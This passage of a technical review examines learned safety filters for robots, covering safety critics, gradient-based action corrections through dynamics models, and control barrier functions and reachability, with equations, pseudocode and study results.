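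This is good evidence that the shape of the critic matters, but weaker evidence about collision avoidance, because the scores mostly measure tracking accuracy. The network also learned to predict the present deviation by regression, without a Bellman recursion, and Durkin and colleagues leave objectives over several steps to future work. Their filter has no threshold, so it pushes every action towards the lowest predicted cost. That suits a reactor with a target temperature, but it could keep a delivery robot from moving, because standing still often has the lowest risk of collision.

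### A guardrail for a frozen policy

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) worked with policies they could not retrain, so their filter could not rely on a penalised policy. They added a second kind of risk estimate, a random search before the gradient steps, and an emergency controller.

Chen and Nan's critic has two outputs. The *hard* output estimates the risk of a collision on a scale from 0 to 1, and its Bellman target stops accumulating after a collision. The *soft* output estimates a future cost that builds up earlier, when the robot is close to an obstacle, moving towards it, or about to spend time in a warning zone around it. The critic receives seven to nine numbers, such as the direction away from the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach, instead of the full state.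 Chen and Nan first trained it on a mixture of task-oriented, random, evasive and deliberately colliding behaviour, because a competent policy rarely visits the states for which the critic most needs training data.

At each step, the guardrail passes the action if the robot isn't moving towards the nearest obstacle. If the robot is very close and the hard risk is high (at least 0.5 in the maze tasks), a *recovery actor* takes over, a network that adds an evasive movement to the proposed action. In between, the guardrail looks for a small correction when any of these conditions holds:

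- The hard risk is at least 0.4.
- The hard risk is at least 0.3 and the soft cost is at least 7.
- Two copies of the critic disagree about the hard risk by at least 0.3.

To find a correction, the guardrail samples 64 random actions near the proposed one. It keeps those that lower the hard risk, picks the best four and improves each with eight gradient steps. These steps reduce a weighted sum of hard risk, soft cost and distance from the proposed action, and a projection pulls back any action that moves too far from the proposed one. Starting from several points makes it less likely that all of them end in a poor local minimum. This addresses the same problem as the convex network without restricting the critic's shape.

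The test for accepting a correction only requires the hard risk to fall by 0.0005, for example from 0.6000 to 0.5995. USL instead keeps correcting the action until the risk is below a fixed threshold or the steps run out. The hard risk at which the recovery actor takes over also varies a lot between tasks, from 0.5 in the mazes to 0.8 for one robot arm and 0.97 for another, so a designer can't read the critic's output as a probability that means the same thing in every task.

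Chen and Nan tested the guardrail in simulated mazes, on a Panda robot arm reaching past obstacles, and on a Meta-World benchmark task in which an arm carries an object over a wall. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one collision.

| Task | Policy alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| Large maze | 65.3 | 41.3 |
| Panda arm | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-World arm | 94.0 | 13.3 |

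Task success hardly changed in the mazes, stayed at 100 per cent for the Panda arm, and rose from 90.0 to 95.3 per cent in Meta-World, where the policy alone sometimes got stuck against the wall. The Panda arm needed 11 per cent more steps, and its average minimum clearance rose from 3.9 to 13.2 millimetres. Chen and Nan count any approach within 20 millimetres as a collision, so zero collisions are compatible with that average only if they measured clearance from the edge of the 20-millimetre zone.

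In the mazes, the dynamic window approach, a simpler classical technique that scores candidate motions by hand-written rules, came close to the guardrail. It had collisions in 39.0 and 50.3 per cent of episodes, and slightly fewer collisions in total than the guardrail. Recovery RL did worse than no filter in the large maze, with collisions in 69.0 per cent of episodes. In Meta-World, depending on its threshold, Recovery RL either prevented nearly all collisions but never completed the task, or completed 92 per cent of tasks but collided in 97.3 per cent of episodes.

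Chen and Nan also tested the guardrail with parts switched off, in separate runs with slightly different baselines. In the medium maze, collisions fell from 62.3 to 46.3 per cent of episodes with small corrections alone, to 41.7 with the recovery actor alone and to 30.7 with both. In the large maze, the corrections led to fewer collisions than the recovery actor (46.3 against 51.0 per cent of episodes), perhaps because the long corridors leave more time for early adjustments. In Meta-World, adding corrections to the recovery actor cut the share of time in collision from 3.3 to 0.5 per cent, and the recovery actor intervened less often. The corrections clearly help, but these tests don't separate the effect of the gradient steps from that of the random search that precedes them.

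The guardrail kept some of its benefit in unfamiliar conditions. When Chen and Nan added a narrow wall that was absent in training, the guardrail reduced collisions from 70 to 44 per cent of episodes. In another test, they pushed the robot towards danger for five steps, during which the guardrail had no control. Collisions fell only from 78 to 66 per cent, and the share of pushes after which the robot survived the next ten steps rose from 81 to 85 per cent.

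These experiments all ran in simulators that supplied exact distances to fixed obstacles, and the results for each arm come from a single training run. Chen and Nan also point out a risk in training the critic while the guardrail is active. When the guardrail prevents a collision, the critic trains on a dangerous state followed by a harmless outcome, and over time it may come to underestimate the danger. They compare this to medical records in which the sickest patients receive the most treatment, so a severe illness can look mild. Part of each training batch comes from the original data, so the critic continues to train on earlier collisions.

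### Training a network to output the correction

Chen and Nan say the search is the main obstacle to running their guardrail in real time, and suggest training a network to imitate its results. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, had already trained a network to produce corrections directly. One policy proposes an action $\hat a$ for the task, and a second, the *safety editor*, receives the state and the proposal and outputs a change $\Delta a$. The robot executes $\hat a+2\Delta a$, clipped to the permitted range. The factor of 2 lets the editor reverse even an extreme proposal.

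The editor learns by minimising

$$\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)+\max\{0,\;Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\}$$

where $a$ is the edited action and the weight $\lambda$ rises when violations exceed a target rate. Training still uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action, but to adjust the editor's weights. On the robot, one pass through the editor replaces the whole descent.

The second term measures how much expected reward the edit loses, whereas most filters measure how far the action moves. In one racing scene, the task policy steers left around an obstacle and the editor steers right. These actions are far apart but equally good for finishing the race, so the edit loses no expected reward. When Yu and colleagues replaced this term with the distance between actions, the car barely learned to race around obstacles. The choice made little difference in their navigation tasks, where most edits were small.

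The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps, fifty times stricter than the usual limit for these navigation tasks. On four tasks with a simulated car, the editor caused up to 200 times fewer violations than an unconstrained policy with a similar success rate. A single policy with twice the usual network size and a Lagrangian penalty did worse overall, so the editor's extra parameters don't explain the gain.

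An editor gives designers less control than gradient steps do. A designer can change USL's threshold on a finished robot, and the filter will compare each new action with it. The editor's trade-off between safety and reward is built into its weights, and it doesn't check its own output. Yu and colleagues also hold that the task policy must keep learning alongside the editor, because every change in the editor changes the effects of the policy's actions.

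More recent work suggests that this last requirement is not absolute. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a filter network to correct the actions of a frozen policy for a real robot hand with sixteen joints. A weight on the correction lets the operator make the filter more or less cautious without retraining. The hand had to move objects such as a wineglass and a knife into a long series of positions without dropping them. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46.

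## The case for differentiating through a learned dynamics model

A safety critic detects only the kind of danger its training labels describe. In *SIGN*, for example, a predicted probability above 0.5 means that the drone will come within a fixed safety distance of an obstacle, and that distance is part of the labels. An engineer who wants a larger distance has to retrain the critic or guess at a lower threshold. Networks that output the correction directly have the same drawback.

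A dynamics model predicts a state and a separate function scores its risk, which keeps the physics separate from the definition of danger. Backpropagation through both gives a gradient for the action. Song's filter for cars and delivery robots works this way. The main argument for this approach is that a designer can replace the scoring function without changing the policy or the dynamics model.

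### From a predicted state to a gradient

The filter predicts the next state $s'=f(s,a)$ and scores it with a safety cost $c(s')$. The cost has to change gradually with the state, because a 0-or-1 collision cost is flat almost everywhere and gives a gradient of zero. The chain rule then yields

$$\nabla_a\,c\big(f(s,a)\big)=J_a^{\top}\,\nabla c(s'),\qquad J_a=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

The *Jacobian* $J_a$ is a matrix with a row for each state component and a column for each action component. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the next state changes with one component of the action. Multiplying the transpose of $J_a$ by the cost gradient adds up the ways each action component affects the cost.

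Take the delivery robot driving towards a wall, with a distance $d$ to the wall, a speed $v$ and control steps of 0.1 seconds. Its model is

$$d'=d-0.1\,v-0.005\,a,\qquad v'=v+0.1\,a$$

so the Jacobian is $(-0.005,\ 0.1)^{\top}$. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. A reasonable cost is the amount by which this exceeds the distance to the wall, $c=v^2/2-d$, whenever that is positive. At 2 metres per second the cost gradient is $(-1,\ 2)$, and the gradient for the acceleration is

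$$(-0.005)\times(-1)+0.1\times 2=0.205$$

Nearly all of this comes from the speed. If the cost depended on distance alone, the gradient would be 0.005, and a filter with the same step size would hardly brake.

### Several steps with the policy in the loop

To look further ahead, the filter applies the model repeatedly and lets the policy choose every action after the first:

$$s_1=f(s_0,a),\qquad s_{k+1}=f\big(s_k,\pi(s_k)\big)$$

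A small change in the first action shifts $s_1$. That shift affects $s_2$ in two ways, because the physics carries it forward and because the policy reacts to it. With $A_k=\partial f/\partial s$, $B_k=\partial f/\partial a$ and $K_k=\partial\pi/\partial s$, all taken at step $k$,

$$\frac{ds_{k+1}}{da}=(A_k+B_kK_k)\,\frac{ds_k}{da}$$

Each step multiplies the shift that it receives from the step before, so the Jacobians multiply:

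$$\frac{ds_k}{da}=(A_{k-1}+B_{k-1}K_{k-1})\cdots(A_1+B_1K_1)\,B_0$$

If the total risk is the sum of the costs over $H$ steps, its gradient with respect to the action $a$ is $\sum_{k=1}^{H}(ds_k/da)^{\top}\nabla c(s_k)$, which backpropagation computes in a single backward pass. Each $ds_k/da$ is a product of one Jacobian per step, so it can grow or shrink very quickly with $k$. For example, ten factors of 1.5 multiply to about 58, and ten factors of 0.5 to about 0.001.

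The policy's reaction can greatly change the effect of a correction. Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared for one step and then coasts. It is 5 millimetres further from the wall after that step than it would have been without braking, and 95 millimetres further after ten steps. If the policy instead targets 2 metres per second and makes up half of the lost speed at every step, the gain after ten steps is only 20 millimetres. A gradient with the policy in the loop includes this effect, although it still assumes that the filter won't intervene again at the next step.

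Song's filter predicts ten steps, or one second, ahead and uses the highest predicted cost instead of the sum, so the gradient comes only from the most dangerous predicted moment. Song tested two reduced versions in the simulated junction. Replacing the gradient with a fixed push raised the collision rate from 4.8 to 6.1 per cent, with overlapping margins of error, and lowered the success rate from 81.6 to 68.4 per cent. In the other version, the critic scored only the current state, and the collision rate was 9.2 per cent. This second result is weak evidence for prediction, because the current state doesn't depend on the action being corrected. That leaves no gradient to follow, and Song does not explain how this version chose its corrections.

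Better evidence comes from a task unrelated to collisions. In *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model*, He, Bakowicz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated body with 700 muscles imitate recorded human movements. At test time they adjusted each action by gradient steps through the learned model, looking 16 steps (about 0.3 seconds) ahead with the policy in the loop. Five gradient steps reduced the average position error, measured relative to the pelvis, from 18.2 to 13.5 millimetres, and reduced failures from an average of 3 of the 108 test movements to none. Halving the horizon removed over a third of the improvement in tracking the body's position in the room. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from planning ahead rather than from a one-step correction.

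Their model was accurate enough for this, with a prediction error over those 16 steps about a third of the policy's tracking error. But they did not run the correction in real time, and it optimized the same objective the policy was trained on. The experiment therefore supports the gradient calculation but doesn't test whether the correction would work as well with a new safety cost.

### The filter in pseudocode

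A complete filter adds a threshold that triggers the correction, a penalty on departing from the policy's action, and clipping to what the motors can deliver:

```
risk(s, a):
    s ← f(s, a)
    R ← c(s)
    repeat H − 1 times:
        s ← f(s, π(s))
        R ← R + c(s)
    return R

filter(s):
    a_nom ← π(s)
    a ← a_nom
    repeat at most K times:
        if risk(s, a) ≤ δ: stop repeating
        g ← gradient of risk(s, a) with respect to a
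        a ← a − η · (g + β · (a − a_nom))
        a ← clip(a, a_min, a_max)
    return a
```

Here $\delta$ is the threshold, $\eta$ the step size and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2$.

The penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero when $a=a^{\text{nom}}$. A filter that takes only one step therefore controls the size of its correction through the step size alone. With more steps, the penalty pulls the action back toward $a^{\text{nom}}$, and if $\beta$ is large, the action may settle where the risk is still above the threshold.

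The loop's last action can also be worse than an earlier one. He and colleagues guard against this by scoring every intermediate action, including the policy's own, and executing the best. This reduced their position error from 14.0 to 13.5 millimetres compared with executing the last action. Choosing the best-scoring action only helps if the model's scores are right, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) warns that optimising actions through a learned model leads the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data.

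### Attaching a new cost

Some direct evidence supports the claim that designers can add costs after training. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, used a simulated arm that picks up a can and drops it into a box. The arm was controlled by a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a short sequence of actions remains. The policy was trained on human demonstrations that included several ways of carrying the can, many of which tilted it.

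Zoellner and colleagues added a rule at run time that the can must stay within 5 degrees of upright. They wrote it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities may change over time, which also provides a numerical score for how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. A separately trained world model predicted the can's motion, and the filter followed the score's gradient back through the model to correct the actions, both during denoising and for a few steps afterwards.

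Violations fell from 84 to 4 per cent of 50 runs, and the arm completed the task every time. Sampling several action sequences from the policy and choosing the best one according to the same model and rule left violations at 82 per cent. The gradient steps evidently produced behaviour that the policy seldom produced by itself. However, the test covered only one task and one rule, and the world model was trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, which included both tilted and upright cans.

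In *DynaGuide*, Du and Song (2025; Shuran Song, not the author of the junction study) let a user define the objective with images of desired or undesired outcomes. A dynamics model predicts an internal representation of the scene at a much later time, and the gradient adjusts the actions to bring this prediction closer to the desired images and further from the undesired ones. Because the model predicts the later scene in a single pass, computing the gradient doesn't require the long product of Jacobians. In simulation, the steered policy avoided undesired behaviours almost perfectly while still doing other tasks. On a real arm, a publicly available policy steered this way reached for a red cup hidden behind a grey one in 80 per cent of trials, although the policy alone usually took the nearer cup. Choosing a cup is a much easier requirement to meet than never hitting anything, since an occasional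 wrong choice does no damage.

Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, are more sceptical of gradients. They point out that many safety rules are yes-or-no, and that knowing whether an arm touches a wine glass doesn't show which way to move the arm. A designer has to substitute a smooth cost function that rises near the glass, which discourages contact without ruling it out. They also object that guidance during denoising evaluates this function on an average of the actions the policy might still choose. If the policy could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average may go straight through it.

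The paper's own method moves a finished action to the nearest safe one, adds noise in proportion to the distance moved, and has the policy remove the noise. It repeats this until the policy produces a safe action. In a shelf task with obstacles that the policy had never encountered, the method completed the task without a collision in 81 per cent of runs. The success rate was 32 per cent with gradient guidance and 55 per cent when the nearest safe action was executed directly. The costs in this test were computed from geometry, so errors in a learned model can't explain the poor result for gradient guidance.

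The averaging problem does not affect a filter that corrects the policy's finished action, as in the pseudocode, but every filter of this kind has the problem that yes-or-no rules provide no gradient. The two studies may also differ because of their tasks. A can's tilt changes smoothly as the arm moves, whereas an obstacle in the middle of the path leaves separate routes around it, and small steps may not get from one route to another.

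A new cost function must also depend on something the model predicts. If the delivery robot's model tracks only distance and speed, no cost function based on its predictions can protect a fragile load from tipping over.

### ConBaT

Safety costs are often hard to write down, so the scoring function must also be learned from data. Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023), in *ConBaT*, trained one for simulated cars that steer by range measurements. They started with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which takes a history of up to 16 recent states and actions. It included a policy that imitates good driving and a world model that predicts an internal representation of the next state. They then froze this network and added two critics. The first, $C(s)$, gives safe states positive scores and unsafe states negative ones. The second, $C_f(s,a)$, scores the next state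 directly from the current state and action.

The only labels say whether a recorded run ended in a crash. Every state in a safe run counts as safe. In a run that crashed, only the last state counts as unsafe, and the steps shortly before it get no label, because nobody knows when the crash became unavoidable. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- A classification loss pushes $C$ above 1 on safe states and below −1 on unsafe ones.
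- A smoothness loss, $\max\{0,\ (1-\alpha)\,C(s_t)-C(s_{t+1})\}$ with $\alpha=0.1$, penalises a positive score that drops by more than a tenth in one step. This is a discrete form of the barrier condition from control theory.
- A consistency loss, $|C_f(s_t,a_t)-C(s_{t+1})|$, makes the second critic agree with the first critic's score for the state that actually followed.

The smoothness loss was essential. In a simulated office, the policy alone crashed in 35 per cent of runs. Adding a filter whose critics were trained without this loss raised the crash rate to 63 per cent, while training them with a well-chosen weight on the loss lowered it to 18 per cent. Without the loss, nothing in the training makes the score decline before a crash, so a warning may come too late or point the wrong way.

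When $C_f$ predicts an unsafe next state, the filter looks for a small change $\Delta a$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert\Delta a\rVert+\max\{0,\,-C_f(s,\hat a+\Delta a)\}$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's proposal. One to three gradient steps per action were enough, and extra steps gave no further benefit. The threshold had a much larger effect. On a small race track, intervening only below a score of −0.05 left crashes in 37 per cent of runs, intervening below 0 left them in 5 per cent, and intervening below 0.2 left them in fewer than 1 per cent.

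Meng and colleagues trained on one race track, Playground, and tested on it and two harder tracks, with 128 runs on each. The policy alone crashed in every run. With the filter, it crashed in 0 per cent of runs on Playground and Silverstone and 61.7 per cent on Austin. Fine-tuning the policy on the new tracks did much less, with crashes in 96.9 per cent of runs on Silverstone and 100 per cent on Austin. The filter therefore transfers to some new tracks. But these cars are an easier test than a robot with many joints, because their only action is a steering angle and the gradient has to supply little more than the correct choice between left and right.

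The study also compared the two ways of scoring an action. The first predicts the next state with the world model and passes it to $C$, so the gradient runs through the model. The second uses $C_f$ directly. The table shows the results on Playground.

| Filter | Runs with a crash (%) | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63 |
| World model, then state critic | 1.56 | 200 |
| Direct critic, raw action as input | 3.91 | 78 |
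| Direct critic, action processed by the transformer | 0.00 | 130 |
| Direct critic, no world model during training | 4.69 | 130 |

Meng and colleagues chose the direct critic with the processed action. They write that it needs more computation than the world-model version, but their measurements show the reverse. The two versions differed by two crashes in 128 runs, and some of their other tests of the chosen design on this track had one crash instead of none. They don't report results for the world-model version on the harder tracks, where differences were larger. On Silverstone, for instance, the direct critic with the raw action crashed in 54.6 per cent of runs.

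### The MPC baseline and the ban on straight lines

In the office simulation, ConBaT crashed less often than every alternative tested, including an MPC planner. At each step, this planner took a 5-by-5-metre section of the map around the car, turned the edges of the obstacles into circles, and planned a path that avoided them all. Meng and colleagues searched over its settings and chose a horizon of ten steps and a margin of 0.2 metres. The planner took 35,580 seconds to complete the test runs, compared with 852 for ConBaT, because it solved an optimisation problem with many obstacles at every step.

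This comparison is weak evidence about MPC in general, because a differently designed MPC planner drove safely in the same office, at least for runs of about 110 steps. That planner searched the map for paths between given points, and it produced the collision-free demonstrations that ConBaT learned from. Meng and colleagues had to disturb the planner deliberately to obtain crashes.

They also tested whether the filter could enforce an unrelated rule. They labelled every straight stretch of driving as unsafe and trained a new critic on these labels, keeping the policy, the world model and the rest of the transformer frozen. The car then drove in curves even along straight corridors. This supports the claim that a new safety definition doesn't require a new policy or a new model. However, the rule couldn't simply be added at run time, because it needed its own labels and another round of critic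 training. For this test, they also show only plotted paths and steering angles, without a violation rate.

### A critic trained on falls

Falls are a harder case than steering because they can develop over many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, by Ju, Peters and Arenz (October 2026), trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within the next $H$ steps. A fall $n$ steps away gets a training weight of $0.95^n$, because more distant falls are less certainly linked to the present state. A fall 20 steps away therefore counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The robot falls less often as it learns, so Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and fill 80 per cent of every training batch with them.

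The method trains five critics and uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the most pessimistic part of a distribution. At the chosen setting, this is roughly the average of the two lowest scores. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five scores measures how much the critics disagree.

Let $h$ be the safety score, with a margin of 0.5. The filter requires the next score to satisfy

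$$h(s')\ \ge\ h(s)-0.5\,\big(h(s)-0.5\big)$$

so the surplus over the margin may at most halve in one step. From a score of 0.9, the next score must be at least 0.7. Call this required score $r$, the predicted next score for the policy's action $q$, and the gradient of that prediction with respect to the action $g$. Linearising the prediction and allowing a violation of $\sigma\xi$, with $\xi\ge 0$, gives the quadratic program

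$$\min_{a,\,\xi}\ \lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\rho\,\xi^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q+g^{\top}(a-a^{\text{nom}})+\sigma\xi\ \ge\ r$$

and its solution is

$$a=a^{\text{nom}}+\frac{[\,r-q\,]^+}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\rho}\;g$$

Without the term $\sigma^2/\rho$, this would be the same projection as in the linear layer, with the sign reversed because a high score is now good. The extra term weakens the correction when the critics disagree. The weight $\rho$ is 1,000, so if the scores are probabilities, as the plots suggest, the term has little effect except where the gradient is almost flat, where it prevents very large corrections. Suppose the predicted score is 0.1 too low and $\sigma$ is 0.3. With a gradient of length 0.3, the term reduces the correction by about 0.1%. With a gradient of length 0.003, it reduces the correction from about 33 units to 3.

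Disagreement thus has two opposite effects. It lowers the CVaR score, which makes the filter intervene sooner, and it also makes the intervention weaker.

The policy trains with the filter in place, using the standard algorithm PPO and an additional *anticipation loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anticipate}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mu(s)-\tilde a\rVert^2\big]$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\tilde a$ is the filter's output. The policy learns to propose actions that need little correction. This also keeps corrections small enough for the tangent to stay accurate. It means, however, that the results apply to a policy and filter that trained together and not to a filter added to a finished policy.

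### Quadrupeds under disturbance

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven terrain while either adding large random errors to its actions or suddenly pushing its body and joints. Their filter kept the robot upright more often than PPO alone and, in most conditions, more often than PPO with a learned barrier function. PPO alone failed quickly even when action errors were rare.

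The critic also predicted falls earlier than a predictor built with the method of SafeFall, an earlier system whose training labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. On flat ground, the critic predicted falls an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps (0.24 seconds) for the SafeFall predictor. On uneven ground, the averages were 25 and 17 steps. But the critic raised more false alarms, in 7.4 per cent of cases on flat ground compared with 1.6 per cent for the SafeFall predictor.

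Among horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. A one-step horizon tended to do worse under strong disturbances, and extending the horizon to 50 steps reduced the robot's reward and sometimes even its success rate. (The list of settings in the appendix gives a horizon of 5 steps, which doesn't match any of these tests.)

### Model gradients against direct critics

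Ju and colleagues built two versions of their filter. In the first, the critic scores states, and the filter obtains the gradient by differentiating through a model of the next step. The model is MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator that can compute derivatives, rather than a learned model, and it uses standard values for quantities such as mass and friction. In the second, the critic takes the state and action together, as $C_f$ does in ConBaT.

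They prefer the direct critic because the simulated robots in their tests differ from the standard model, as a real robot would. During one run on uneven ground, the simulator-based version predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the score of the actual next state stayed near 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections. The direct critic learns from recorded transitions, so its training already includes the variation in mass, friction and outside forces. When the robot was pushed, the direct critic kept it upright more often than the simulator-based version did.

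The simulator-based version did better when action errors were frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the direct critic's sensitivity to noise in one of its inputs. A likely reason is that random errors produce actions unlike those in the training data, whereas the equations of motion still apply to unusual actions. A learned dynamics model would have this advantage only as far as it generalises beyond its training data.

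Both teams therefore ended up with direct critics, but their reasons and the strength of their evidence differed. ConBaT's world-model version was slower, and its slightly higher crash rate could be chance. In the quadruped study, the simulator's assumptions did not match the robots tested. Neither study shows that gradients through a model are generally worse. Neither tests adding a new cost at run time, which would require retraining a direct critic first.

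A model can still be useful to a filter that doesn't differentiate through it. In ConBaT, leaving the world model out of training raised crashes on Playground from 0 to 4.7 per cent, even though the direct critic never uses it while the car is driving. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) trains a safety critic on runs simulated entirely inside a world model learned from camera images. On the robot, the filter evaluates candidate actions with the critic directly. A new rule requires new labels and a new critic, but the world model can be used to generate the training runs.

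## The case for requiring a barrier or reachability function

The filters described so far lower the risk that a network predicts. Many control theorists object that this proves nothing about safety unless, whenever the predicted risk is acceptable, some available action will keep it acceptable at the next step. Without that property, a filter can lower the predicted risk at every step and still lead the robot into a state it can't escape from. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end. Before any sweets leave the bag, it is already too late for a correction to the arm's next movement to prevent the spill.

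### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(s)$ has the certifying property by definition. The best-known version, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed with cars in mind, works in continuous time and assumes that the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot s=f_0(s)+G(s)\,a$$

Here $f_0$ is the motion that happens without any action, and $G$ describes the effect of the action. The safe set contains the states where $h(s)\ge 0$, and it must not overlap with the failure set. In the simplest form of the definition, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, $h$ is a control barrier function if

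$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \nabla h(s)^{\top}\big(f_0(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -k\,h(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

with a constant $k>0$. The left side is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise $h$, given the limits of its motors. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h=0$, some action must be able to stop it from falling at all.

The filter then solves

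$$\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)^{\top}\big(f_0(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ge -k\,h(s)$$

This is a quadratic program like the linearised one in the first section, but its constraint is already linear because of the physics, so there is no linearisation error.

The proof of forward invariance is short. Every action that the filter allows satisfies $\dot h\ge -k\,h$, so

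$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{kt}h\big)=e^{kt}\big(\dot h+k\,h\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

The product $e^{kt}h$ therefore never decreases, which gives $h(s(t))\ge e^{-kt}\,h(s(0))$. If $h$ is non-negative at the start, it stays non-negative for ever.

In discrete time, the condition is that some allowed action satisfies $h(f(s,a))\ge\alpha\,h(s)$, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of $h$ that must remain after each step. After $t$ steps, $h(s_t)\ge\alpha^t h(s_0)\ge 0$. The proof relies on a suitable action existing at every step, which the definition guarantees. A threshold on a safety critic does not guarantee this. For example, an action with a predicted risk of 0.09 may lead to a state where every action has a risk of 0.5. The quadruped filter of Ju, Peters and Arenz has a constraint of the barrier form, but nothing guarantees that its learned score can always satisfy it.

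For a robot that sets its own velocity, the distance $d$ to a wall is a barrier function. The distance shrinks at the approach speed $v$, so the barrier constraint is $v\le k\,d$. With $k=1$ per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away and at 0.1 metres per second from 0.1 metres away. With $k=5$, it may approach five times as fast at each distance, so the filter intervenes later and more abruptly.

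As with the linear layer, distance alone is a poor signal for a robot whose actions set its acceleration. In continuous time, the action doesn't appear in the constraint, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a filter then can't enforce it, even with unlimited motor power. The designer has to include speed in the barrier or use a more complex "high-order" barrier.

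If an engineer doesn't check $h$ against the real action limits, the quadratic program may have no solution, which can also happen with the linear layer's program. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive checks that certify in advance where a solution exists, but only for linear systems, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. The dynamics model must also be accurate. When there are disturbances, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves invariance only for a relaxed version of the original set.

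### The worst future margin under the best control

Few robots are simple enough for an engineer to write down a barrier function by hand. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability provides a general recipe. It starts from a *margin function* $\ell(s)$, which is negative in the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the robot's radius. The safety value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

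Each way of controlling the robot has a smallest margin that the robot will ever have, and the reachability value $V$ is the largest of these. If the best route passes obstacles at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 metres, $V$ is 0.1 metres. If every route ends in a collision, $V$ is negative. The sign of $V$ therefore shows whether the robot can still stay safe. An ordinary safety critic doesn't show this, because its predicted risk can be high because the policy is careless or low because failures are rare.

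Splitting the future into the present moment and everything after it gives a fixed-point equation:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a\in\mathcal A}V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

It follows that $V(s)\le\max_a V(f(s,a))$, so in every state some action keeps the value from falling. Wherever $V(s)\ge 0$, that action also satisfies the barrier condition for any $\alpha$. The exact value function is therefore a barrier function inside its safe set, which is the largest possible.

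Computing $V$ on a grid is feasible only for small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, a car described by three numbers needs a million points, and the seven joint angles of a robot arm need $10^{14}$. Reinforcement learning can approximate $V$ instead, but the fixed-point equation is awkward to learn from because it has more than one solution. A constant below every margin satisfies it too. The usual remedy is a discounted version:

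$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each application of this equation shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so there is only one solution and repeated updates converge to it.

Discounting weakens the certificate, however. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the present margin is 1, and the best next state has a value of $-0.005$, so failure is unavoidable from there. Failure is then unavoidable from the present state too, but its value is $0.01\times 1-0.99\times 0.005$, or about $+0.005$. Bringing $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this error, and filters also require a value somewhat above zero. Both measures help in practice, but neither restores the proof by itself.

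### Switching at the edge or correcting smoothly

A safety value can drive two kinds of filter. A *least-restrictive* filter leaves the nominal policy alone until the value falls to a threshold $\epsilon$, then switches to a fallback policy that maximises safety. A barrier filter starts correcting actions earlier and makes smaller changes. For the velocity-controlled robot, a least-restrictive filter allows full speed until the robot is almost at the wall, whereas the barrier filter slows it gradually.

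In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove that a switching filter that uses ordinary Q-learning keeps the robot safe if it has the optimal Q-function. They reward the robot for staying safe and penalize failure, with a penalty that grows over time to cancel the discounting. The best achievable value is then positive in states where the robot can stay safe and negative where it can't. The proof doesn't cover the network they trained. They acknowledge that zero may not separate the two kinds of state for that network, and they raise the threshold by hand until the filter works.

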